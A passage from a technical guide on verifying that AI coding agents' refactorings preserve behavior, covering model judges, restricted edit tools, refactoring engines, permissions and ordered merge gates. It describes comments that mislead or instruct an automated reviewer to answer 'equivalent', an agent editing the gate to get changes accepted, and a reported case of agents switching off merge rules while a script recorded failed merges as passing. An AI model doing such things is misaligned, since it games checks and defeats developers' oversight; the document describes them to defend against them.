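        return -discount
```

The comment bears directly on the question the judge has to answer, and nothing in the diff would confirm or refute it. Such a comment can mislead the judge even if its author doesn't intend to deceive anyone. When Heumann's agents rebuilt a game, comments justifying the changes were enough to get wrong code past the reviewing agent. An author who does intend to deceive could go further and use a comment to instruct automated reviewers to answer "equivalent".

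The accuracy figures for Java don't cover this risk, because Gheyi and colleagues removed all comments from their examples. They later inserted comments into 40 of the original programs, and GPT-5.4 made no errors on those, but the comments were neutral and didn't suggest a verdict.

A team can use a parser to remove comments from both versions of the code before showing the code to the judge, and can withhold the agent's description of the change. Names and strings can still mislead the judge, as can other files if it explores the repository. These steps also remove some of the information about intent that made the judge attractive.

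### Using a fallible judge as a first filter

Low cost is the best argument for using a model despite all this. In the Java study, GPT-5.4 took about three seconds and cost about a third of a cent per pair, hundreds of times less than the Rocq proofs for short C programs. Larger changes cost more to judge, especially if the model has to explore a repository, but using a model can still save money if its verdict is used only to choose the next step.

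For example, a team could let the judge refuse changes but never approve one on its own. In the illustration above, 186 of the 200 harmful changes would go back to the agent immediately. The slower checks would then run on 758 changes instead of 1,000, including the 14 harmful ones the judge missed. Gheyi and colleagues likewise recommend models for triage, with a cheap one screening every change and a stronger one examining the doubtful cases. Oliveira and colleagues used a model that reads diffs to look for bugs in Python refactoring tools.

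A judge is more useful still if it has to support each refusal with a test, as in the Java study. If the test passes on the old version and fails on the new one, the difference is real, even if the model is unreliable. The team only has to confirm that the test is repeatable and that the promise covers its inputs and observations. This check would have ruled out both of GPT-5.4's false alarms about reflection. If the model can't produce such a test, developers can still use its suspicion to decide which callers and edge cases to test first.

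## Restricting the edits an agent can make

The checks described so far look for changes in behavior after an agent has edited freely. A team can instead restrict the agent to operations designed to preserve behavior, such as inserting a comment or renaming a variable. The agent still decides where to work and what to write, but an ordinary program makes the change. An agent that can only insert comments never retypes a function, so it can't drop a line of code while doing so.

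### A tool that can only insert comments

Suppose a file contains only the `total` function, and the agent makes this request:

```python
insert_comment("shop.py", before_line=5,
               text="The discount comes off once.")
```

The tool then does the following:

1. It checks that the user has allowed edits to this file and that the file parses.
2. It checks that a statement starts on line 5, with nothing but indentation in front of it. If not, it refuses the request.
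3. It splits the text at every line break, including a lone carriage return, which Python also treats as the end of a line. It refuses text that contains other control characters.
4. It puts the statement's own indentation and `# ` in front of each line of text.
5. It writes the old bytes up to line 5, then the new comment, then the remaining old bytes.
6. It parses the new file and compares its tokens, without the new comment, with those of the old one. If they differ, it restores the old file.

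Steps 3 and 4 keep the agent's text from becoming code. If the text is `Done.` followed by a line break and `s = 0`, the file gains the comment `# s = 0` and not an assignment. Step 2 is necessary because a comment isn't harmless on every line. In the middle of a multi-line string, it would become part of the string. It can also cut a statement in two:

```python
    return s \
    - discount
```

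The backslash joins the two lines. A comment between them would end the statement after `return s`, and the function would ignore the discount without any error.

Other languages need their own version of step 3. A tool for C has to reject text that ends in a backslash, and a tool for Java has to reject text that contains `\u`. A tool that writes block comments also has to reject the characters that close them.

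The tool still has to check the content of the text. For comments that other tools read as instructions, it needs the same rules as a check on finished edits, including rules about where a new comment may go. It can't check whether a comment is true, so a person still has to read the comments but no longer has to search the diff for changed code. Step 6 should never find a difference, but it is included to catch mistakes in the tool, which is now part of the trusted base.

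### Editing named parts of the syntax tree

Most coding tasks require changes to more than comments. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), from AWS AI Labs, lets an agent read and edit code by naming parts of the syntax tree, for example `shop.py::Cart::total` for a method `total` in a class `Cart`. One tool, `readCode`, returns a complete function or class, or a summary of a large file. The other, `editCode`, inserts, replaces or removes a named part. It adjusts the indentation of new code and saves the file only if the result has no syntax errors.

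Coding agents usually edit by quoting the old text exactly and supplying its replacement. The edit fails if the quotation is slightly wrong or the text appears twice. In one example, deleting a function this way required reproducing about 44 lines, while `editCode` required about two.

Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Solved with text edits | Solved with CODESTRUCT | Cost with text edits | Cost with CODESTRUCT |
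|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | $574 | $462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | $151 | $102 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | $41 | $57 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | $365 | $321 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | $56 | $46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | $2.36 | $1.46 |

GPT-5-nano gained the most because it had often failed to produce any patch with text edits. This happened on 233 tasks, compared with 36 when it used CODESTRUCT. GPT-5 gained only six tasks, which could be chance. On CodeAssistBench, a set of 135 tasks in seven languages, four of the six models gained only one task each.

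The cost savings are more convincing, although much of the benefit came from reading code rather than editing it. GPT-5-mini solved 5.2 percentage points fewer tasks without `readCode` and 1.4 points fewer without `editCode`, but removing `editCode` also raised its costs by 38.7%. Parsing added little delay. A call to `editCode` took about a fifth of a second, and all tree operations together took less than 0.8% of GPT-5's running time.

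These restrictions don't guarantee that an edit preserves behavior. `editCode` rejects an edit only if it can't find the named part or if the result doesn't parse. It would save a version of `total` with the `return` inside the loop. It would also delete a function that other files still call, because it checks only one file at a time. But it does limit where an edit can introduce a mistake. Replacing `total` leaves the existing code outside `total` unchanged, so a reviewer knows which function to read.

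### Refactoring engines as tools

A refactoring engine carries out code editor commands such as "rename", "extract method" and "move". Some editors have their own engine, while others use a language server, a separate program that analyzes the code and sends the results to the editor. Before changing anything, an engine should check the command's preconditions, the conditions under which the change preserves behavior.

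For a rename, the new name must not already refer to something else where the old name is in use. Suppose an agent shortens the parameter `discount` to `s`, for "savings", by replacing the text:

```diff
-def total(prices, discount=0):
+def total(prices, s=0):
     s = 0
     for p in prices:
         s = s + p
-    return s - discount
+    return s - s
```

The file still parses, but every order now costs nothing because references to the parameter resolve to the existing variable `s` instead. A rename engine works out which definition each name refers to, so it detects the collision and rejects the rename. If the new name is unused, such as `rebate`, the engine renames the parameter and also updates callers that write `discount=5`.

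"Extract method" has more preconditions. The engine has to pass in every variable that the extracted lines read and return every variable they change. It also has to handle any `return` or `break` that would leave those lines early. "Move" requires that every name in the moved code still refers to the same thing.

*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRenameAgent, which makes sets of related renames in Java and works only through such an engine. In one such set, Apache Flink developers changed the concept `JoinHint` to `QueryHint`, which meant renaming 24 classes, methods and variables across 39 files. The agent can edit files only with IntelliJ IDEA's rename command and a find-and-replace tool that changes nothing but comments. IntelliJ checks whether a rename would hide a variable or change which method a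 call reaches. If a check fails, the agent receives the error message and can plan again.

The researchers report no compilation or semantic errors from these renames. When GPT-4o-mini edited the code directly, 45% to 92% of the files it modified in each project failed to compile. However, the researchers assumed IntelliJ's engine was correct and didn't test whether its renames changed behavior.

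An engine also can't determine which renames the developer wants. On a benchmark of 1,573 recent renames, CoRenameAgent with the model o4-mini found 53% of them, and 45% of its suggestions were right. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini found 73%, but only 28% of its renames were right. The comparison favors CoRenameAgent because a simulated developer accepted or rejected each of its suggestions, and Codex got no such feedback.

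Giving a general agent the same kind of tool isn't enough. Bellur and colleagues gave Claude Code rename commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. On ten sets of renames from Flink, Claude Code found 27% of the renames, and 21% of the renames it made were correct.

Agents may also ignore such tools when they have a choice. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) reports a small study of three Claude models that could use text search, a language server or both. The models used the language server in 0% to 6% of cases when the task was to find the file that needed changing, and in 45% to 57% when it was to list every caller of a function.

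When Opus 4.8 listed callers using text search alone, 24% of them were wrong, and using the language server eliminated these false matches. But the model missed about a third of the true callers either way. Agents with text search succeeded at every rename across several files, while agents given only the server's list of locations failed three-quarters of the time because they missed a caller.

In that experiment, the server only located the references and the agent made the edits, so the result isn't evidence against rename engines. But it suggests that a team wanting an engine's protection should take away the agent's ordinary editor when it provides the engine.

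Xu also found that when a language server renames something, it doesn't update names inside comments and strings. The old names are only untidy in comments, but they can break a program in strings. For example, the Python call `total(cart, **{"discount": 5})` will crash if the rename changes the parameter `discount` but not the string.

For extractions, a model can suggest which lines to extract while the engine makes the change. *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) describes EM-Assist, an IntelliJ plugin that combines a model's suggestions with the editor's own analysis of the code. In a sample of 1,752 cases, its developers had found that up to 76.3% of the raw suggestions were wrong.

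### Behavior-changing bugs in a refactoring engine

An agent that calls a refactoring engine inherits the engine's bugs, such as those Gheyi and colleagues collected for Java. In August 2026, Oliveira and colleagues reported similar problems in Rope, an open-source refactoring tool for Python.

A Python developer with ten years of experience read the diffs of 217 refactorings that Rope had completed without an error in TextBlob, a language-processing library of about 3,000 lines. The refactorings were of seven kinds, and the developer judged that 64 of them had changed behavior. "Inline method", which replaces calls to a method with the method's body and then deletes the method, accounted for 52 of the 64.

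After grouping cases with the same cause, the researchers had 13 distinct bugs. They reduced each to a short program that reproduced it and reported all 13 to Rope's developers. The researchers counted 12 reports as accepted, and a maintainer called the other a request for an unsupported feature. The count is generous, because they treated a report as accepted if it was still labelled a bug and no maintainer had rejected it.

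One bug involves TextBlob's class `WordList`, a list that converts each string added to it into the library's own `Word` type. It does this partly by overriding Python's built-in list method `extend`. When asked to inline the overriding method, Rope deleted it but left a call to it. That call then ran the built-in `extend`, which stored plain strings without raising an error. In another case, Rope extracted a value into a new function but placed the function below the class that used it, so the file crashed on import.

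The researchers recommend preconditions that would have caught many of these bugs:

- Refuse to inline or rename methods with a special meaning in Python, such as `__new__`, or abstract methods.
- Check that every name and import still resolves after the change.
- Check that a move doesn't make two files import each other.

The figure of 64 out of 217 isn't an error rate for everyday use, because an automatic procedure chose the targets, all from one project, and many were methods that a developer would have no reason to inline. The developer who judged the cases saw only the diffs. The researchers tried to reproduce the bugs by hand in PyCharm, PyDev and Visual Studio Code, wherever those editors offered the same refactoring, and saw no similar problems. The choice of refactoring engine therefore matters, and an agent's successful call to an engine doesn't prove that behavior stayed the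 same.

### One rule applied everywhere

When the same change is needed in hundreds of places, the agent can write a rule and leave the edits to a transformation tool. The tool always makes the same edits from the same rule and the same code, so reviewers can concentrate on the rule. In Comby, which matches code patterns in many languages, a rule might look like this:

```
match="len(:[x]) == 0"
rewrite="not :[x]"
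```

`:[x]` stands for any piece of code. The rule changes `if len(prices) == 0:` to `if not prices:`, a common Python cleanup, but it can change behavior in two ways. If `prices` is `None`, the old line raises an error and the new one doesn't, as with the shortcut for empty orders. The rule also doesn't put parentheses around the matched code, so `len(a or b) == 0` becomes `not a or b`, which Python reads as `(not a) or b`. A reviewer can spot either mistake more easily in a two-line rule than in a diff of 300 edits, but if nobody does, the tool repeats it wherever the pattern matches.

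A merge gate can ensure that the agent's change contains no edits that reviewers didn't see. It runs the rule on the old version and rejects the change unless the result matches the agent's version byte for byte.

Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, tested how well models write such rules. They gave three models about 2,200 human edits to Java and Python code and asked for rules, written in three rule languages, that would reproduce the edits. The best model, GPT-5.4, did best with Ast-Grep, which matches parts of the syntax tree. Depending on the set of edits, 73% to 93% of its Ast-Grep rules ran. Of those, 49% to 68% produced the same syntax tree as the human edit.

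Many of the edits were bug fixes, so these figures measure how often a rule captured the intended change, not how often it preserved behavior. Some rules were too specific to reuse, and others matched code they shouldn't have. Allain and colleagues recommend that a person review the rules, and that developers break complex refactorings into smaller ones.

*SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to replace one Python library with another. A model first writes small example programs, tests for them and versions that use the new library. An agent then turns each example into a script for PolyglotPiranha, a transformation tool from Uber, and revises the script until the converted program passes its tests. This worked for 61.6% of the examples, averaged over nine pairs of libraries.

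The researchers then picked suitable scripts by hand and ran them on 18 real projects. In ten projects, every test that had passed before still passed, though two of those had only one or two such tests. Three projects lost all or nearly all of their passing tests, including one that went from 2,499 to none. The failures typically came from scripts that changed some uses of a library but not others, which can break a program even when each change is correct.

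The opposite error is just as easy to make. In the study by Bellur and colleagues, the agent OpenCode ran a script that replaced `doc` with `document` throughout a project, causing more than 3,700 unneeded renames.

### File and path permissions

Current coding agents can restrict edits by location, but they don't restrict them by their effect on behavior. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require approval. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program, not the model, enforces these rules, while instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md only influence what the model tries to do.

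Rules for shell commands check the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that they aren't a security boundary. For firmer limits on files, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a command can reach. According to a University of Vermont guide, path rules govern the agent's built-in file tools, while the sandbox governs shell commands and any programs they start. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can still write to the agent's working folder by default, so the sandbox then protects the rest of the machine but not the repository.

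Codex has permission profiles, which were still in beta when OpenAI documented them in *Permissions*. A profile sets each path to `read`, `write` or `deny`, and applies to the commands that Codex runs on the user's machine. This one lets those commands read the whole project but change only the `src` folder:

```toml
default_permissions = "tidy-src"

[permissions.tidy-src.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

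[permissions.tidy-src.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src" = "write"
```

The more specific entry takes precedence, so `src` is writable although the folder around it isn't. With this profile, a command can change anything inside `src`, but it can't weaken the tests or rewrite AGENTS.md if those files are outside `src`.

An edit tool's restrictions can't guarantee anything about the whole repository if the agent has another way to write files, as happened with CODE-KIT in OpenHands. The merge gate must also compare the final repository with the version the agent started from.

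### What restricted tools can't do

Many harmless edits, such as replacing the loop in `total` with `sum` or switching to a faster algorithm, don't correspond to any command in a refactoring engine. A team can write a rule for the loop, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is safe for decimal prices. If the agent has no tool for a job, it has to either leave the job undone or go back to editing freely, in which case its finished edits have to be checked.

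Working through an engine can also take longer. CoRenameAgent averaged five minutes per task, compared with two for Codex. But it used far fewer tokens, about 77,000 compared with 1.5 million, and cost about 30 cents.

Refactoring support varies by language. Java has mature refactoring engines, while Ramos and colleagues describe a well-documented lack of refactoring tools for Python. Language servers support more languages. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) gives agents language servers for six programming languages, and adding another language requires only installing its server. Serena, an open-source tool that Xu describes, lets agents edit code by symbol in more than 40 languages.

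But the servers differ in quality. Xu had to switch Python servers because the first missed too many references to serve as a standard. Tools also often can't edit code inside strings. PolyglotPiranha can't change the web page templates that some Python programs keep in strings, and SPELL succeeded on only 13.3% of its examples for a pair of template libraries.

A comment-insertion tool is much easier to provide for a new language, because it doesn't need to determine what any name in the program refers to.

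## Combining the checks before a merge

A comment-insertion tool handles one kind of edit, but an agent's pull request often contains several. A merge gate can choose a check for each edit, starting from what the agent claims about it, and try the cheapest checks first:

1. Compare the tokens and syntax trees. If they match and the edit follows the rules on special comments, accept it.
2. Otherwise, compile both versions and compare the output. If it matches, accept the edit.
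3. Otherwise, try to prove the versions equivalent, or run both on the same inputs. Accept the edit if there is a proof, and refuse it if the versions differ on a permitted input.
4. Send whatever remains to a person, along with the results so far.

A mismatch in step 1 or 2 only means the check couldn't confirm that the edit preserves behavior, so the gate sends the edit to the next check. LLVM's BOLT project used a similar order when its build server skipped further tests for commits that left the binary unchanged.

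An edit needs to pass only one of these steps, so a single unsound step could let harmful edits through. The list therefore has no step in which a language model accepts an edit.

### One pull request, four claims

Suppose an agent opens a pull request titled "Tidy the shop code, no functional change". It contains four commits:

| Commit | Claim | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a comment above the loop in `total` | Comments only | Matching tokens and trees | Accept |
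| Renames `s` to `subtotal` | Local rename only | Matching compiled instructions | Accept |
| Replaces the loop with `sum` | Same results for whole cents | Test runs and a person | Accept after review |
| Raises `max_discount` from 50 to 60 in `settings.toml` | No functional change | A person | Refuse |

The comment passes step 1, and the rename passes step 2 as long as no code reads the names of local variables.

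The rewritten loop fails both steps, and a proof isn't practical for Python, so the gate runs both versions on 3,000 random orders priced in whole cents. If all the results match, the versions differ on at most about 0.1% of such orders, with 95% confidence. These runs don't test whether the shop stores prices as whole cents, so a reviewer has to confirm that.

The settings file isn't source code, so the gate requires it to stay identical and sends any difference to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees that some customers would now get a larger discount, which contradicts the title. The commit that changes the settings file belongs in a separate pull request with its own tests, and the other three commits can merge without it.

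### Google's migration pipeline

Google has used an ordered series of checks on a large scale. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe a system that changes ID numbers from 32 to 64 bits so that the company doesn't run out of them. An earlier migration of a single ID by hand had taken about two years. The new system finds code that may use an ID, and a version of Google's Gemini model rewrites each file. The result must then pass six validators, ordered from cheapest to most expensive:

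1. The model returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changes more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The new file parses, and its syntax tree differs from the old one.
4. The model, shown both versions, confirms that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The regression tests pass.

The migration needs a real change, so the system compares the trees and discards any edit that leaves the tree unchanged, whereas a "comments only" check would accept it. In one example, the model had only added a comment next to an ID.

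Google's pipeline accepts a file only if it passes all six checks, whereas the gate described above accepts an edit once a single sound check confirms it. Requiring every check to pass reduces false accepts, but false rejects accumulate across the checks. Google's system rejected good edits when a project's tests were already failing, and when tests relied on stored expected outputs that the system couldn't regenerate. Running the tests on the old version as well would identify the failures that the edit didn't cause.

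Over twelve months, three developers used the system to complete 39 migrations with 595 code changes. The model wrote 36% of the changes alone, developers revised its work in another 38%, and they wrote the remaining 26% themselves. The developers estimated that the system had halved the time a migration took, but had no exact time records.

In one of the paper's examples, a line of code reads the first bit of an ID at position 31. For a 64-bit ID it should read position 63, but the old line still compiles, so a build doesn't catch the mistake. A test can reveal it only by using a large enough ID, so the prompt included an instruction to use larger numbers in the tests. Developers also inspected every change, and the owners of the code had to approve it. For two widely used IDs, teams released the changes gradually and watched for problems.

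### Indicators that can't accept an edit

Some lightweight checks only flag possible changes in behavior. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each refactor 450 Java files from 15 projects. A program then checked whether features such as public methods, exception handling and conditions remained. Depending on the model, 81.8% to 90.0% of the refactored files passed the combined check. The researchers say the indicators don't prove equivalence and the files still need compilation, testing and human review.

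A method can keep its name and parameters while the code inside it changes completely. One of REFINE's checks even allows a file to lose up to 15% of its methods.

Another check, on whether important calls to `assert` and `fail` had survived, passed for only 57.1% of files. The combined indicator can't include this check, because it passed more often than that. The 57.1% is suspicious because exactly 257 of 450 files passed for each of the three models, although the models edited in very different ways. The check may have been reacting to something in the original files.

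In an ordered gate, indicators like these could quickly send back an edit that removes a public method. They couldn't justify accepting one.

### Tangled changes

A tangled change mixes edits with different purposes, such as a new feature and a refactoring. The feature is meant to change behavior, so an equivalence check will reject the whole change without showing whether the refactoring preserved behavior.

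In the first version of *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that 53.9% of agents' refactorings occur in tangled commits. They used a tool that detects refactorings by comparing syntax trees, and found 15,451 in Java commits by agents. Of these, 8,324 were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. In a later version, they counted 51,412 refactorings and put the share at 36.6%.

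The researchers inferred tangling from the wording of commit messages, so neither figure measures it directly. Their list of words that signal refactoring includes "add" and "fix", so a commit called "Add gift vouchers" would count as openly declared refactoring even if it was tangled. A pure refactoring with a vague message, however, would count towards the 36.6%. About nine in ten of the commits came from OpenAI's Codex.

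Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring Runaway*, measured tangling more directly by examining 3,691 patches that agents had written for Java bug reports and feature requests, none of which was mainly about refactoring. Only 21.43% of the patches contained a refactoring, compared with 36.72% of human developers' patches for the same tasks. The models were older, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tangling is also common in human work, and *Atomizer* (2026) reports that 11% to 40% of commits combine unrelated changes. But agents can go much further in single cases. Tian and colleagues cite an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files.

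When a change mixes refactoring with a new feature, a team can split it into commits that each contain only one or the other. The refactorings should come first where possible, so that the gate can compare each one with the version just before it. The feature then goes through ordinary tests and review.

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes RucTangle, a tool that automates splitting a patch into commits. An agent groups the edits by purpose and orders the groups. An ordinary program then applies the groups one at a time and checks after each that the project's tests still load. If they don't, the program tries a different order, then has the agent revise the plan, and as a last resort merges neighboring commits. The final code must match the result of the original patch exactly, so the splitting can't introduce a change of its own.

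Some edits have to go in the same commit. In one example, a patch replaces `local` with `sqlite` in a list of storage systems and also changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. If these changes are separate commits, in either order, the program can't start after the first one.

RucTangle kept every version runnable for all 131 agent patches tested. Four other methods left at least one broken version in 20.6% to 37.4% of the commit histories they produced. However, a runnable version can still fail its tests, and an agent's description of a commit can be wrong. In a related bug-repair experiment, a misleading commit message led agents to keep reconsidering a correct repair.

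Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents put cleanup in separate commits and submit evidence with each refactoring. The evidence should list the affected callers, the checks the agent ran, and what those checks don't cover. A gate should rerun the checks, but the list helps a reviewer see what remains to be checked.

### Changes outside the source code

Even if every source file passes, the program may behave differently because something else has changed:

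| What changed | How it can alter behavior | What the gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and lock files, which record exact library versions | A new library version returns different results | Require identical files, or treat the update as a change in behavior |
| Build scripts | The build leaves out a file or turns off assertions | Require identical scripts, or compare the built programs |
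| Generated files | An agent edits one by hand, and the next build overwrites it | Run a trusted generator again and compare the bytes |
| Test data | New expected results hide an error | Test the new code with the old data |
| Database migrations, which change how a database stores its data | The new structure loses or converts existing data | Run the migration on a copy, then have a person review it |
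| Anything the agent did outside the repository | It deleted a backup or changed a live service | Limit the agent's permissions and inspect its command log |

The simplest rule for a pull request described as making no functional change is to reject any difference in the first five kinds of file unless a specific check covers it. The comparison doesn't show actions outside the repository.

### Protecting the gate

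An agent that can edit the gate can get any change accepted. It could add an exception for one file, replace the parser, or alter the reference version so that the gate compares the new code with itself. The checker, its settings and the reference version must therefore be stored where the agent can't modify them, and the agent's account must not be able to switch the gate off.

*Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a working gate for projects that accept machine-checked proofs from strangers' agents. Contributors can't write to the project's repository, so they submit pull requests from their own copies. The gate repeats every check from source on the project's side. It takes its rules from the merge base, the last commit the pull request and the shared code have in common, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. The merge command won't run if a required check is missing.

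One of Choir's checks confirms that a contributor hasn't changed the theorem to be proved. For two of its three proof languages, the check compares only the theorem's text, and Qi and Weber warn that a contributor could change what the theorem means without changing its wording. The same can happen in ordinary code. The line `total(cart)` stays the same if an agent edits an import so that `total` refers to a different function. A gate therefore has to compare everything the code depends on, as well as the function the agent says it edited.

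The gate must also merge exactly what it checked. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a code computed from its contents and history. If the gate records the hash and merges only that commit, any edit the agent makes after the check is left out of the merge.

The shared code may also change while the check runs. Suppose one pull request renames `total` to `order_total` and updates every caller, while another adds a new call to `total`. Each works alone, but the merged code crashes at the new call because `total` no longer exists. A merge queue prevents this by combining each pull request with the latest shared code and checking the result before merging it.

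Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, found such failures at a startup, where agents had switched off the merge rules around individual merges and a script had recorded four merges as passing when none had passed the required test.

### A 189-file change without human review

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a large change checked mainly by the agent that made it. The agent edited 189 files in a coding assistant with 717,725 lines of TypeScript so that closing the window would no longer stop a running AI request. The agent first wrote a specification and compared it with the existing code in 14 rounds. It then wrote the new code and compared that with the specification in 17 more rounds.

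These rounds corrected about 201 defects before anyone ran the program. No person reviewed the code. The work took three days and cost $2,430, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in the first manual test or in about thirty later sessions.

The 189-file commit, labelled "feat", is poor evidence about preserved behavior because it added a feature. A separate 99-file commit, labelled "refactor", moved existing code into a reusable library and was not intended to change anything on screen. The phrase "no test oracle" in the paper's full title refers to the new feature. The project already had a large unit test suite for existing behavior, which showed no regressions after the work.

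The agent stopped checking its code after two consecutive rounds without a finding. But it had made only 2 corrections in round 5, then 28 over the next three rounds, and it still made 10 in round 15, just before the two rounds with none. A round without findings is therefore weak evidence that few defects remain, especially since every round used the same model, which could have missed the same defects each time.

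The thirty sessions are also weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample of normal use, a bug could still affect up to about 10% of sessions. When a reader asked in the online discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm acknowledged not knowing whether the agent had made the right choices where the specification was ambiguous.

The case shows that an agent can make a very large change and leave a program usable, but not that all the old behavior survived or that other teams could get the same result. Abenhaïm's company makes the agent, and outsiders can't inspect the program's source code, although the session logs are public. An ordered gate could have tested the 99-file refactoring separately, for example by feeding recorded AI responses to the old and new versions and comparing what appeared on screen.

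### The six methods compared

The table assumes that the agent can't alter the check or its settings.

| Method | What a pass means | Main false accepts | Main false rejects | Run-time cost | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree comparison | The code is the same apart from comments and layout | Comments that tools read; programs that read their own source | Renames and almost all refactorings | Milliseconds per file | Low: a parser and a list of special comments for each language |
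| Compiled output | This build contains the same instructions | Code left out of the build; changed data files | Refactorings that compile differently; shifted line numbers | Two builds | Medium: repeatable builds |
| Equivalence proof | Results match for all permitted inputs, in a model of the language | A wrong model or precondition; effects the model omits | Timeouts and unsupported features | Under a second to many hours | High: a formal model and reviewed preconditions |
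| Tests and fuzzing | No difference appeared on the inputs tried | Untested inputs and unobserved effects | Flaky tests; tests tied to internal details | Seconds to hours | Medium to high: good tests or an input generator |
| Language-model judge | The model found no change in behavior | Any change the model overlooks or misjudges | Harmless edits the model misunderstands | Seconds to minutes | Low: a prompt and a set of known examples |
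| Restricted editing tools | The edit came from an operation designed to preserve behavior | Bugs in the tool; other ways to write files | Harmless edits that no operation covers | Usually seconds per operation | Low for comments, high for a new refactoring engine |
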